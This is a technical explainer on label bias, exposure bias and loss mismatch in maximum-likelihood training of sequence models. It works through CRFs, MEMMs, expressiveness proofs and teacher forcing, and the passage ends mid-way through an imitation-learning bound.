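# Label bias, exposure bias and loss mismatch in maximum-likelihood training of sequence models

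## How sequence models are trained and used, and the three problems

A sequence model assigns probabilities to ordered strings of symbols, such as the words of a translation, the sounds of an utterance or the grammatical tags of a sentence. Speech recognisers, translation systems and large language models all use one. Engineers usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training sequences as probable as possible. In practice, they train the model to predict the next symbol from the correct symbols so far, and repeat this billions of times.

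Researchers have named three problems with this recipe. Label bias means that certain models cannot lower the total probability of a path when later input is evidence against it. Exposure bias means that a model continues correct text in training but continues its own text in use, which may contain errors. Loss mismatch means that training minimizes a next-symbol loss, while people judge whole outputs by a different measure.

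### From tokens to a training loss

The symbols of a modern language model are tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some 10,000 to 100,000 entries. With 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts a hundred tokens long, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out, so nobody can store a probability for each. The chain rule of probability gets round this by splitting the probability of a sequence into a product:

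$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

A model built this way is called autoregressive, and the preceding tokens $w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}$ are called the prefix. The chain rule holds for any distribution over sequences, so this factorization can represent any such distribution as long as each factor may depend on the whole prefix.

For each prefix the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

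$$p(v\mid \text{prefix})=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model is locally normalised because softmax makes the probabilities sum to one at every step. A globally normalised model adds up the scores along a complete sequence, exponentiates the total, and divides once, by the sum of the exponentiated totals for all complete sequences (the partition function). That sum usually has far too many terms to compute, which is the main practical reason local normalisation is more common.

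Maximum likelihood now takes a convenient form. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so making a training sequence probable is the same as minimising

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the next-token cross-entropy, which is 0.69 if the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. The prefix in every term comes from the training text, regardless of what the model would have generated there. This practice is called teacher forcing, and Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, traces it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that using correct prefixes follows directly from the chain rule and maximum likelihood, so training on other prefixes no longer maximises the likelihood. Correct prefixes also make training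 fast, because a transformer, the network behind current language models, computes the predictions for all positions of a known text in one pass, whereas generation needs a pass for every new token.

For the training sentence "the ship left the harbour", the table compares the prefixes used in training with those in a generation run where the model happens to produce an unlikely token at the third step.

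| Step | Prefix in training | Token to predict | Prefix in generation | Token produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | the | (start) | the |
| 2 | the | ship | the | ship |
| 3 | the ship | left | the ship | ship |
| 4 | the ship left | the | the ship ship | ? |
| 5 | the ship left the | harbour | the ship ship ? | ? |

The training text probably contains no sentence that begins with "the ship ship", so from the fourth step on, the quality of the output depends on how the model extrapolates to a prefix that was absent from training.

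### Producing and scoring an output

A decoding method turns a trained model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but it can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is "the" with probability 0.6 or "she" with probability 0.4. The most probable token after "the" has probability 0.5, and "left" has probability 0.9 after "she". Greedy decoding starts with "the" and produces a two-token sequence with probability 0.30, while "she left" has probability 0.36.

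Beam search reduces the risk by keeping the $K$ best-scoring partial outputs at each step. With $K=2$ it would keep both first tokens and find "she left". It is still a heuristic for finding the mode, the most probable complete output, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to $K$. It typically added one or two points of BLEU in the translation systems of the mid-2010s, according to *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015).

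Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability and appends it to the prefix. If the probabilities are not adjusted, the result is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole sequences. These samples look quite unlike the mode, which is the most probable sequence. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts.

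Plain sampling sometimes picks improbable tokens. If these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly include at least one, and the model must then continue from it. Practitioners therefore divide the scores by a temperature below one, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, or use top-p (nucleus) sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95. Aboulalaâ reports that by 2026 conversational systems had abandoned beam search for sampling with these adjustments. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, still recommend beam search where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation.

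Researchers long scored translations with BLEU, which compares the output with a human reference. BLEU calculates the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. If the reference is "the ship left the harbour", the output "the ship left the port" has shares of 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which give a score of 0.67. The output "the ship left the teapot" gets the same score. BLEU is a crude stand-in for human judgement, but unlike the training loss, it evaluates whole outputs. Speech recognition uses edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the output from the correct transcript.

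### Covering the data or avoiding what it lacks

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It gives different answers in its two directions. With $P$ for the data and $Q$ for the model,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

is the forward KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ the reverse. The forward KL equals the average training loss minus the entropy of the data. No choice of parameters affects that entropy, so maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL exactly.

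Two outcomes, A and B, are enough to show the difference.

| Data (A, B) | Model (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The forward KL is larger in the upper row, where the model nearly omits something that makes up half the data. The reverse KL is larger in the lower row, where the model puts half its probability on something that is almost absent from the data. As the 0.01 approaches zero, the larger KL in each row goes to infinity and the smaller one approaches 0.69.

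Both divergences are zero when the model equals the data, so the direction matters only if the model cannot match the data. Suppose a corpus contains only "good morning" and "guten Tag", in equal numbers, and the model draws the second word independently of the first. Minimising the forward KL gives each word a probability of one half, so the model produces both greetings, but half of its output is "good Tag" or "guten morning". Minimising the reverse KL excludes these hybrids entirely, so the best model produces "good morning" every time or "guten Tag" every time. The forward direction is usually called mode-covering and the reverse mode-seeking, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) attaches the same condition to these terms, that the model family is not expressive enough.

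Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argued from this that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for anyone who wants natural-looking samples. A judge checks whether the model's output could be real, which is closer to what the reverse KL measures. His argument assumes that the judge's sense of what is plausible matches the true distribution. It also doesn't provide a ready training method, because the reverse KL requires the probability of the model's outputs under the data distribution, and engineers have only samples from that distribution. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) links his point to exposure bias, because a model that covers too much will more often generate prefixes that never appeared in training. "Good" followed by "Tag" is a small example of such a prefix.

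### Three names for three parts of the recipe

Ranzato and colleagues introduced the term "exposure bias" in November 2015 for models that train only on the data distribution and never on their own predictions. Their paper also described, but did not name, the conflict between training with a word-level loss and evaluating with BLEU, and it proposed the MIXER algorithm to address both problems. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, called the conflict "loss-evaluation mismatch" and added a third problem, label bias, which they took from a 2001 paper by Lafferty and colleagues on labelling sequences. *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) lists the same three problems and attributes them the same way. By 2018, papers proposing new training methods routinely opened with the two problems Ranzato's group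 had described, as *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (2018) does.

Label bias comes from the model family. In a locally normalised model, the continuations of any prefix, right or wrong, share a total probability of one, and later evidence can only change how the model divides that total among them. Exposure bias comes from the training prefixes. Wiseman and Rush stress that it results from a way of training, and an engineer can change the prefixes without changing the softmax. Ou concludes that label bias may therefore be harder to overcome. Loss mismatch comes from the objective. Suppose that at the last step of the ship sentence two models both give "harbour" a probability of 0.5, but one puts the rest on "port" and the other on "teapot". Their cross-entropy is identical because it depends only on the probability of "harbour", the token that occurred, yet any reader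 would prefer the first model.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) separates two claims about exposure bias. The first is that the mismatch between the prefixes a model sees in training and those it generates harms the output. The second is that this harm grows as the text gets longer, because each error makes the next more likely. The second claim made the problem famous, but the definition of exposure bias doesn't require it, and it could be false even if the first is true.

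### What unlimited data would cure

If an engineer had unlimited data and could find the model in the family with the lowest forward KL, some of the three problems would disappear, for different reasons. This thought experiment distinguishes the problems more clearly than their names do.

Start with exposure bias, and with a family large enough to contain the true distribution. The forward KL over sequences splits into one term per step:

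$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\text{prefix}\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot\mid\text{prefix})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid\text{prefix}))\big].$$

No term can be negative, so when the total is zero, the model's next-token probabilities are correct after every prefix that the data can produce. Sampling from the model therefore produces prefixes with the same distribution as those in training, and there is no exposure bias, even though the model never trained on its own output. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a matter of generalisation, that is, of how a model fitted to finite data behaves on prefixes it has not seen.

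The conclusion is sound, but it doesn't rule out a real problem. Aboulalaâ notes that the true distribution of a language generally lies outside the family, however large the network. Errors can then persist after prefixes that only the model produces. The formula weights each prefix by its frequency in the data, so these prefixes have a weight of zero and the loss doesn't constrain what follows them. The greeting model keeps producing "good Tag" however many greetings it trains on.

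Label bias persists even with unlimited training data when a model must choose each output token after reading only part of the input. Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016) prove in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* that, in this setting, locally normalised models can represent strictly fewer distributions than globally normalised ones. Suppose two inputs differ only at the end but require different early output tokens. A locally normalised model must assign probabilities to the early token before reading the part where the inputs differ. The probabilities it gives the two correct outputs, each for its own input, therefore add up to at most one, when they should add up to two. More data cannot help, because this limit applies to every locally normalised model that reads the input this way.

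The constraint disappears if the model reads the entire input before producing any output. Each factor of the chain rule can then depend on the whole input and all earlier outputs, so a locally normalised model can represent any distribution of outputs given inputs. It still cannot take probability back from a wrong prefix, but it can give that prefix little probability in the first place. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) accordingly argues that label bias is absent from standard neural translation, which encodes the full source sentence, but present in simultaneous translation, which does not.

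Ou disagrees with this boundary and finds label bias even in models with no input. His training corpus has three sentences: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and the ungrammatical "Alice like tea". A locally normalised model that conditions on just the previous word gives "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea" the same probability, since "tea" follows "like" and "likes" with equal certainty. A globally normalised model with similar features gives "Alice likes tea" a higher log-probability, −7.06 against −7.79. The example shows that global normalisation can generalise better from a tiny, noisy sample, but not that local models are limited in what they can represent. Andor and colleagues confine their theorem to conditional models and note that for some models without an input, such as context-free grammars, the two kinds of normalisation are equally expressive.

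Even with the exact data distribution, loss mismatch remains in a different form, because the decoder must still choose which output to print, and the right choice depends on the measure of success. The mode, or most probable output, is the best choice only if an output earns no credit unless it matches the reference exactly. Suppose a sentence has three near-identical good translations with a probability of 0.2 each, and one bad one with 0.4. The mode is the bad one. If the measure gives 1 for an exact match, 0.8 for a match between two of the good translations and 0 otherwise, each good translation has an expected score of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the bad one has 0.4. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz advocate for translation, makes this comparison by drawing samples from the model and printing the candidate that agrees best with them on average.

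This remedy works for measures of similarity to a reference, because the model's own samples can stand in for the references, but it does not work for measures of correctness. The likelihood does not depend on whether a statement is true, as Aboulalaâ emphasises, and a perfect model of a corpus repeats a common falsehood as often as the corpus does. Information about correctness has to come from outside the next-token loss.

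## Label bias and conditional random fields, 1991 to 2007

Label bias turned up in speech recognition ten years before it had a name. Most recognisers around 1990 were hidden Markov models (HMMs), which describe an utterance as a chain of unobserved states, such as the successive sounds of a word. Each state depends on the one before it and produces one slice of the sound signal. With $y_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the slice, the model is

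$$p(x,y)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{t-1})\,p(x_t\mid y_t).$$

An HMM is generative, which means that it gives a probability to the signal as well as to the states. A recogniser already has the signal and only needs to find the states, so some researchers built discriminative versions, which give the probability of the states for a known input:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{t-1},x_t).$$

In his doctoral thesis on speech recognition, *Une Approche théorique de l'Apprentissage Connexionniste*, Bottou (1991) found a flaw in models of this kind. In *Structured Learning Systems*, a later account of his research, he calls the flaw "a curious modeling problem" and credits Christopher Burges and John Denker with solving the probabilistic version in 1994.

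McCallum, Freitag and Pereira (2000), in *Maximum Entropy Markov Models for Information Extraction and Segmentation*, applied the same factorisation to text. In a maximum entropy Markov model (MEMM), each factor is a softmax over weighted features of the input, and a feature can be almost any property, such as the word itself, its ending, a capital letter or the layout of the line. These properties overlap, which is awkward for an HMM because it must model how they occur together. In splitting lists of frequently asked questions into their parts, the MEMM had twice the HMM's precision and higher recall. Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001), in *Conditional Random Fields*, described the flaw in MEMMs, named it the label bias problem and thanked Bottou, among others, for alerting them to it.

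### Why a state with one exit ignores the input

Let $\alpha_t(y)$ be the total probability of all paths that reach state $y$ after $t$ inputs. In a MEMM it follows from the previous step:

$$\alpha_t(y)=\sum_{y'}\alpha_{t-1}(y')\,p(y\mid y',x_t).$$

The probabilities $p(y\mid y',x_t)$ sum to one over $y$ for every input, so the probability mass leaving state $y'$ always equals the mass that arrived there. Bottou called this "conservation of score mass". The input affects only how a state divides this mass among its successors. If a state has only one successor, the transition to it has probability one whatever the input.

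Lafferty and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Bottou's thesis, a model that reads letters and recognises either "rib" or "rob". The start state has two exits, both for the letter r. One leads to a chain of states for "rib" and the other to a chain for "rob", and every state in each chain has a single exit. Suppose 60% of the training words are "rib". The table shows both paths for the input "rob".

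| Letter read | Factor on the "rib" path | Factor on the "rob" path |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The model assigns probability 0.6 to "rib" when the input is "rob". In training, the state after r on the "rib" path almost never occurred with an o, but all the probability that reaches this state must still go to its next states. A decoder that picks the most probable path will therefore output "rib" every time and misread 40% of the words.

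More training data won't help, because the only free quantity in the model is the split at the start, and maximum likelihood sets it to the observed 60:40. The average loss is then 0.67 per word. A model that used the vowel could bring the loss to zero, since the vowel identifies the word perfectly.

An HMM with the same states gets the answer right. Suppose that each state produces its own letter with probability 29/32 and each of the other three letters with probability 1/32. The letter o then multiplies the probability of the "rib" path by 1/32 and that of the "rob" path by 29/32, so the probability of "rob" rises from 0.4 to 0.95. The HMM is also locally normalised, but its factors $p(x_t\mid y_t)$ sum to one over the possible letters, so an unlikely letter can lower a path's probability.

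Label bias is most extreme in states with only one successor. *The Label Bias Problem* (Hannun, 2019) compares three states that spread their probability evenly over four, two and one successors. None of them uses the input, yet a path loses three quarters of its probability in the first, half in the second and nothing in the third, so the decoder prefers the path with the fewest choices. In general, the bias favours states whose successor is easy to predict without the input. Language models also have a single successor when a constraint on the output format allows only one next token.

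Bottou discussed two repairs that keep local normalisation. The first is to merge the two states that follow r, so that the paths separate only at the vowel. The merged state has two exits, and the choice between them depends on the input. Such merging is not always possible, and it can enormously increase the number of states. The second is to connect every state to every other and learn a good structure in training. This gives up prior knowledge of the structure, which Lafferty and colleagues point out had proved very valuable in extracting information from text.

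### What the softmax cancels

Denker and Burges noticed that label bias also has a simple algebraic form, which Hannun sets out. Suppose the score of moving from the previous label to a new label $y$ has two parts. One part, $f(y)$, measures how well the new label suits the input, and the other, $g$, measures how plausible the input is after the previous label. Both also depend on the previous label and the current input, which stay fixed here. The softmax gives

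$$p(y\mid y_{t-1},x_t)=\frac{e^{f(y)+g}}{\sum_{v}e^{f(v)+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{f(y)}}{e^{g}\sum_{v}e^{f(v)}}=\frac{e^{f(y)}}{\sum_{v}e^{f(v)}}.$$

The term $g$ is the part that could have lowered the score of the "rib" path at the letter o, but it cancels because it is the same for every candidate label.

Hannun illustrates label bias with a tagger that must label the fragment "cat sat". The model has rarely seen "cat" at the start of a sentence. It gives the wrong labelling, article then noun, a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the correct one, noun then verb, 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. Adding the pre-softmax scores instead gives 26 for the wrong labelling and 103 for the correct one, because the start state's scores for "cat" are all low and have little effect on the total.

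Hannun made up these scores, and we shouldn't expect a locally trained model to have such useful ones. Because $g$ cancels, it doesn't affect the training loss, so training leaves it more or less arbitrary. In *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) ran beam search on the pre-softmax scores of a translation model trained in the usual way, and its BLEU score fell from 27.62 to 4.30. Removing normalisation only at decoding time therefore doesn't work, and the model has to be trained without it.

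Engineers at AT&T, Lucent's Bell Labs and the computer maker NCR had already built such a system to read the amounts on bank cheques. Bottou and Le Cun (2005), in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition*, explain why local normalisation would have hurt it. The system tries several ways of cutting the image of a handwritten or printed amount into characters, and many of the resulting pieces show half a digit or parts of two. A recogniser whose probabilities sum to one over the known characters cannot indicate that a piece is not a character, which would identify the bad cut. The designers therefore let the recogniser output unnormalised scores, trained it to give low scores to badly cut pieces, and normalised once, over all possible readings of the whole cheque.

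On 646 business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. Its predecessor read 68% correctly, rejected 31% and also misread 1%. The comparison is between two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from normalisation.

### Conditional random fields

Lafferty and colleagues turned the same idea into a general probabilistic model for labelling sequences. A conditional random field (CRF) on a chain of labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ uses features $f_k$, each of which depends on two neighbouring labels and on any part of the input, and gives each feature a weight $\lambda_k$:

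$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\Big(\sum_{i}\sum_k\lambda_k f_k(y_{i-1},y_i,x,i)\Big).$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all possible label sequences for the input $x$.

The sum is enormous. With 45 labels, a sentence of 20 words has about $10^{33}$ label sequences. But each feature involves only neighbouring labels, and this allows the model to compute $Z(x)$ step by step. Let $M_i(y',y)$ be the exponentiated score of moving from label $y'$ to label $y$ at position $i$:

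$$M_i(y',y)=\exp\Big(\sum_k\lambda_k f_k(y',y,x,i)\Big).$$

Start with $\alpha_0=1$ for a special start label and 0 for all others, and repeat

$$\alpha_i(y)=\sum_{y'}\alpha_{i-1}(y')\,M_i(y',y).$$

Each $\alpha_i(y)$ is the summed score of all partial sequences that end in $y$, so the value at a special stop label after the last word is $Z(x)$. For 45 labels and 20 words this forward recursion takes about 40,000 multiplications. It differs from the MEMM's recursion only in that the entries $M_i(y',y)$ need not sum to one over $y$.

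In the "rib" and "rob" example, suppose that the first letter contributes 0.6 and 0.4 as before, that a vowel contributes a factor of 10 on the path it fits and 0.1 on the other, and that the final b contributes 1. For the input "rob", $\alpha_1$ is 0.6 on the "rib" path and 0.4 on the "rob" path, and $\alpha_2$ is 0.06 and 4 respectively. Both paths end in the same state, so $Z$ is 4.06, and the probability of "rob" is 4/4.06, or 0.985. The total score has grown from 1 to 4.06, whereas in a MEMM it would have stayed at 1. Lafferty and colleagues wrote that individual transitions can "amplify" or "dampen" the mass they receive.

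The recursion requires each label's score to depend only on nearby labels. In most neural sequence models, the score depends on all the labels before it. The same continuation can then get different scores after two partial sequences that end in the same label, so the recursion can't merge them. Globally normalised neural models therefore usually approximate the sum.

CRF training maximises the probability of the correct labellings. This is a convex problem, so any optimum is global. The 2001 algorithms compare how often each feature occurs in the correct labellings with how often the current model expects it to occur, and raise or lower its weight accordingly. Computing the expected counts requires running the forward recursion, and a backward recursion from the end of the sentence, on every sentence at every iteration. MEMM training needs neither recursion because it trains each local factor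 separately.

### What the 2001 experiments found

Lafferty and colleagues first tested label bias directly. They generated noisy letter sequences from the "rib" and "rob" model, with the 29/32 and 1/32 probabilities used above, and trained a MEMM and a CRF with the same states on 2,000 of them. In a typical run, the MEMM made errors on 42% of 500 test sequences and the CRF on 4.6%. Some errors are unavoidable because the noise turns about one vowel in 32 into the other word's vowel.

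They then tested whether the advantage extends to less contrived data. They drew many random data sets, with five labels and 26 input symbols, in which each label depended partly on the label before it and partly on the one before that. All the models they trained assumed that only the previous label matters, so the researchers could control how wrong the models were. The CRF generally made fewer errors than the MEMM, often 10 to 20% fewer, and the HMM also beat the MEMM. The CRF typically beat the HMM only when the longer-range dependence had at least half the weight. The MEMM did better than the CRF on a few data sets with very low error rates, which the researchers attributed to stopping the CRF's training too early.

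The test on real text was part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels each word of a sentence with one of 45 grammatical tags. The researchers trained on half of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of 1.1 million words, and tested on the other half. The table gives the percentage of words tagged wrongly, for all words and for the 5.45% that did not occur in the training half.

| Words tested | HMM | MEMM | CRF | MEMM with spelling features | CRF with spelling features |
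|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 5.69 | 6.37 | 5.55 | 4.81 | 4.27 |
| Unseen words | 45.99 | 54.61 | 48.05 | 26.99 | 23.76 |

Lafferty and colleagues attribute the MEMM's higher error than the HMM's to label bias. The MEMM's error was 0.82 points above the CRF's, a far smaller gap than the 37 points in the test built to expose label bias. Tagging rarely depends on chains of states that each have only one exit, and most words have an obvious tag. Adding a few spelling features, such as capital letters, hyphens and endings like "-ing", cut the MEMM's error by 1.56 points, enough to beat a CRF without them. Global normalisation helped less, but the CRF's error was still 0.54 points lower when both models had the features.

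The CRF took longer to train than the MEMM. With spelling features, the MEMM converged in about 100 iterations. The CRF with the same features took another 1,000 when it started from the MEMM's weights, and it had not converged after 2,000 when it started from a neutral point.

### The expressiveness theorem

These experiments don't show whether a MEMM does worse because maximum likelihood finds poor weights or because no good weights exist. In *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive*, Smith and Johnson (2007) proved that the second explanation can hold, because for a fixed set of states, MEMMs represent strictly fewer conditional distributions than HMMs and chain CRFs whose scores depend on the same variables. Smith and Johnson credit the idea for the counterexample to Michael Collins, who later co-authored the neural version of the result with Andor and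 colleagues. In that version, scores can depend on all earlier labels and all the input so far, instead of just the previous label and the current symbol.

Let the score $\rho(d_{1:i-1},d_i,x_{1:i})$ depend on the previous labels, the next label $d_i$ and the first $i$ input symbols. The local and global models differ only in how they normalise these scores.

Every locally normalized model is also a globally normalized model, with the logarithms of its local probabilities as scores. The exponentiated total score of a label sequence is its probability under the local model. These probabilities sum to one over all label sequences, so the partition function is 1.

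For the other half of the proof, it is enough to find one global model that no local model can match. Suppose the data contain only two tagged sentences:

| Input | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| a b c | A B C |
| a b e | A D E |

The symbol b has the label B in one sentence and D in the other, and only the next symbol shows which is right. Let the global model add a constant $\alpha$ for every pair of neighbouring labels that occurs in the data (AB, BC, AD, DE), and another $\alpha$ for every pairing of symbol and label that occurs there. For the input "a b c", the sequence A B C collects $2\alpha$ for its label pairs and $3\alpha$ for its symbols. Each of the other 124 sequences of three labels scores at most $4\alpha$. A D E, for example, loses one $\alpha$ because E never labels c. Hence

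$$p_G(\mathrm{ABC}\mid \mathrm{abc})\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+124\,e^{-\alpha}},$$

and the same bound holds for A D E given "a b e". With $\alpha=10$ both probabilities exceed 0.99, and their sum is close to 2.

Now take any local model. Its probabilities for the two correct answers are

$$p_L(\mathrm{ABC}\mid \mathrm{abc})=p(\mathrm A\mid \mathrm a)\;p(\mathrm B\mid \mathrm A,\mathrm{ab})\;p(\mathrm C\mid \mathrm{AB},\mathrm{abc}),$$

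$$p_L(\mathrm{ADE}\mid \mathrm{abe})=p(\mathrm A\mid \mathrm a)\;p(\mathrm D\mid \mathrm A,\mathrm{ab})\;p(\mathrm E\mid \mathrm{AD},\mathrm{abe}).$$

The middle factors belong to the same softmax, since the model has read "a b" and produced A in both cases. They sum to at most 1, and the remaining factors are at most 1 each, so

$$p_L(\mathrm{ABC}\mid \mathrm{abc})+p_L(\mathrm{ADE}\mid \mathrm{abe})\le 1.$$

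Therefore, no local model can equal the global one. The "rib" and "rob" model reaches this bound exactly, giving the two correct readings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

### Lookahead and full input

The proof requires the model to label each symbol before the next one is available. With one symbol of lookahead, the local model can distinguish "a b c" from "a b e" before labelling b, and can give the correct labelling of each a probability of 1. Practical taggers often have some lookahead of this kind.

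No fixed amount of lookahead is enough in general. Suppose a model with a lookahead of one symbol must label "a b b c" as A B B C and "a b b e" as A D D E. When it labels the first b, it has read only "a b b", so the probabilities it gives the two correct label sequences again sum to at most 1. For a lookahead of $k$ symbols, $k+1$ copies of b have the same effect. Smith and Johnson prove the same for MEMMs with any finite lookahead.

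Only access to the entire input closes the gap for good, and for a chain CRF it is possible to write down the equivalent local model explicitly. Let $\beta_i(y)$ be the summed score of all ways to complete the sequence from label $y$ at position $i$, which the backward recursion computes. Then

$$p(y_i\mid y_{i-1},x)=\frac{M_i(y_{i-1},y_i)\,\beta_i(y_i)}{\beta_{i-1}(y_{i-1})}$$

sums to one over $y_i$, and in the product over all positions the $\beta$ terms cancel except for the first, which equals $Z(x)$. The result is the CRF's own distribution. In the "rob" example, $\beta_1$ is 0.1 on the "rib" path and 10 on the other, so this local model already gives the "rob" path a probability of 0.4 × 10/4.06 = 0.985 at the letter r.

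The term $\beta_i$ in the formula summarises all later input and its fit with every possible continuation. A CRF computes it from simple scores, while a local classifier must learn to approximate it directly from the raw sentence. Andor and colleagues note that this approximation requires more powerful learning methods and perhaps more data. They cite a 2008 comparison by Percy Liang and colleagues, in which local classifiers with richer inputs failed to match CRFs on parsing and on finding names in text. Those classifiers were much weaker than today's networks, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a large network can learn when it reads the whole input.

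### Joint models of input and output

The theorem does not extend to context-free grammars, which give a joint probability to a sentence and its parse tree. Such a grammar builds sentences using rules, for instance that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A weighted grammar gives each rule a positive weight and scores a parse tree by the product of its rules' weights. It divides this score by the total score of all trees to get the tree's probability. A probabilistic grammar also requires the weights of the rules that expand the same symbol to sum to one, so it is locally normalised.

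Zhiyi Chi and, separately, Steven Abney and colleagues proved in 1999 that weighted and probabilistic context-free grammars define the same probability distributions over trees, as long as the total score is finite. Chi's conversion turns weights into probabilities using $Z_X$, the total score of all trees that can grow from the symbol $X$. It multiplies the weight of each rule for $X$ by the $Z$ values of the symbols the rule produces, then divides by $Z_X$. For example, if S becomes either "a S", with weight 0.5, or "b", with weight 3, then $Z_S=0.5\,Z_S+3$, so $Z_S=6$. The new weights are 0.5 × 6/6 = 0.5 and 3/6 = 0.5, which sum to one, and every string keeps its probability.

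The $Z_X$ values serve the same purpose as $\beta$ in the CRF. But $Z_X$ sums the scores of all strings as well as all trees, so it does not depend on the sentence, and fixed local probabilities can absorb it.

Smith and Johnson extended the result to parsing, where only the probability of a tree given its sentence matters, and to grammars whose total score is infinite. For example, if A can become "A A" or "a", both with weight 1, there are infinitely many trees and each scores 1. Dividing the weight of the second rule by 8 multiplies the score of every parse of an $n$-letter string by $8^{-n}$, so the relative scores of parses of the same string don't change. The total becomes finite because each such string has fewer than $4^n$ parses. Chi's method then gives probabilities of 0.146 for "A A" and 0.854 for "a".

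An HMM is a special case of a probabilistic grammar, and a chain CRF with the same features is the corresponding weighted grammar, so these two models can also represent the same distributions of labels given inputs. Smith and Johnson conclude that any advantage of such a CRF over an HMM must come from how its weights are estimated or from additional features. Their conclusion applies to the 2001 tagging results, in which the CRF without spelling features beat the HMM by 0.14 points. The MEMM's lower accuracy may have a different cause, since a MEMM that reads only the current word cannot represent some of the distributions that the HMM and CRF can.

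## Compounding errors in imitation learning, 1989 to 2011

An MEMM that tags from left to right also has exposure bias, because it trains on correct previous labels but must use its own predicted labels when tagging. The mathematics of how much error exposure bias can cause comes largely from research on machines that learn to drive or play games by copying an expert.

### The origin of teacher forcing

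In *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, Williams and Zipser (1989) derived an algorithm for training recurrent networks, in which units feed their outputs back into the network at the next step. The algorithm adjusts the weights while the network runs, so it needs no fixed training interval, but it requires a lot of computation. They also named teacher forcing, a technique they said was already in frequent use. In their networks, the trainer replaces a unit's output with the correct value, called the teacher signal, before computing the next step.

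Tsung and Cottrell's 1994 conference paper *Phase-Space Learning* explains why networks that learn repeating signals usually need teacher forcing. Suppose two output units should produce sine waves a quarter-cycle apart, which together trace a circle. An untrained network drifts off the circle within a few steps. The target is still the next point on the circle, as if the network were where it should be, so the gradient points the wrong way. Teacher forcing puts the outputs back on the circle at every step, which makes the gradient useful again.

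However, it has no correct values for the hidden units, so they continue from their current state. Each time the outputs return to a point on the circle, the hidden units have different values, so the network has to learn a mapping that keeps changing.

Teacher forcing also did not guarantee stability. Training taught the network to move from one point on the circle to a point near the next one, but not what to do from a point off the circle. In simple simulations the trained networks returned to the circle anyway, which Tsung and Cottrell found paradoxical. They suggested that stable solutions are often simpler than unstable ones, but warned that this might not hold in harder tasks. To make the solution stable, they added training examples that start near the desired curve and lead back to it. For one standard oscillator, they generated 1,500 examples from its equation, which gives the right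 next point from anywhere, but text has no such equation.

### The quadratic bound

In imitation learning, a learner tries to copy an expert's policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in the states the expert visited. For a language model, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token and the expert is whoever wrote the text, so behaviour cloning is teacher forcing.

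Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of the learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let a run have $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$ in the states the expert visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the run.

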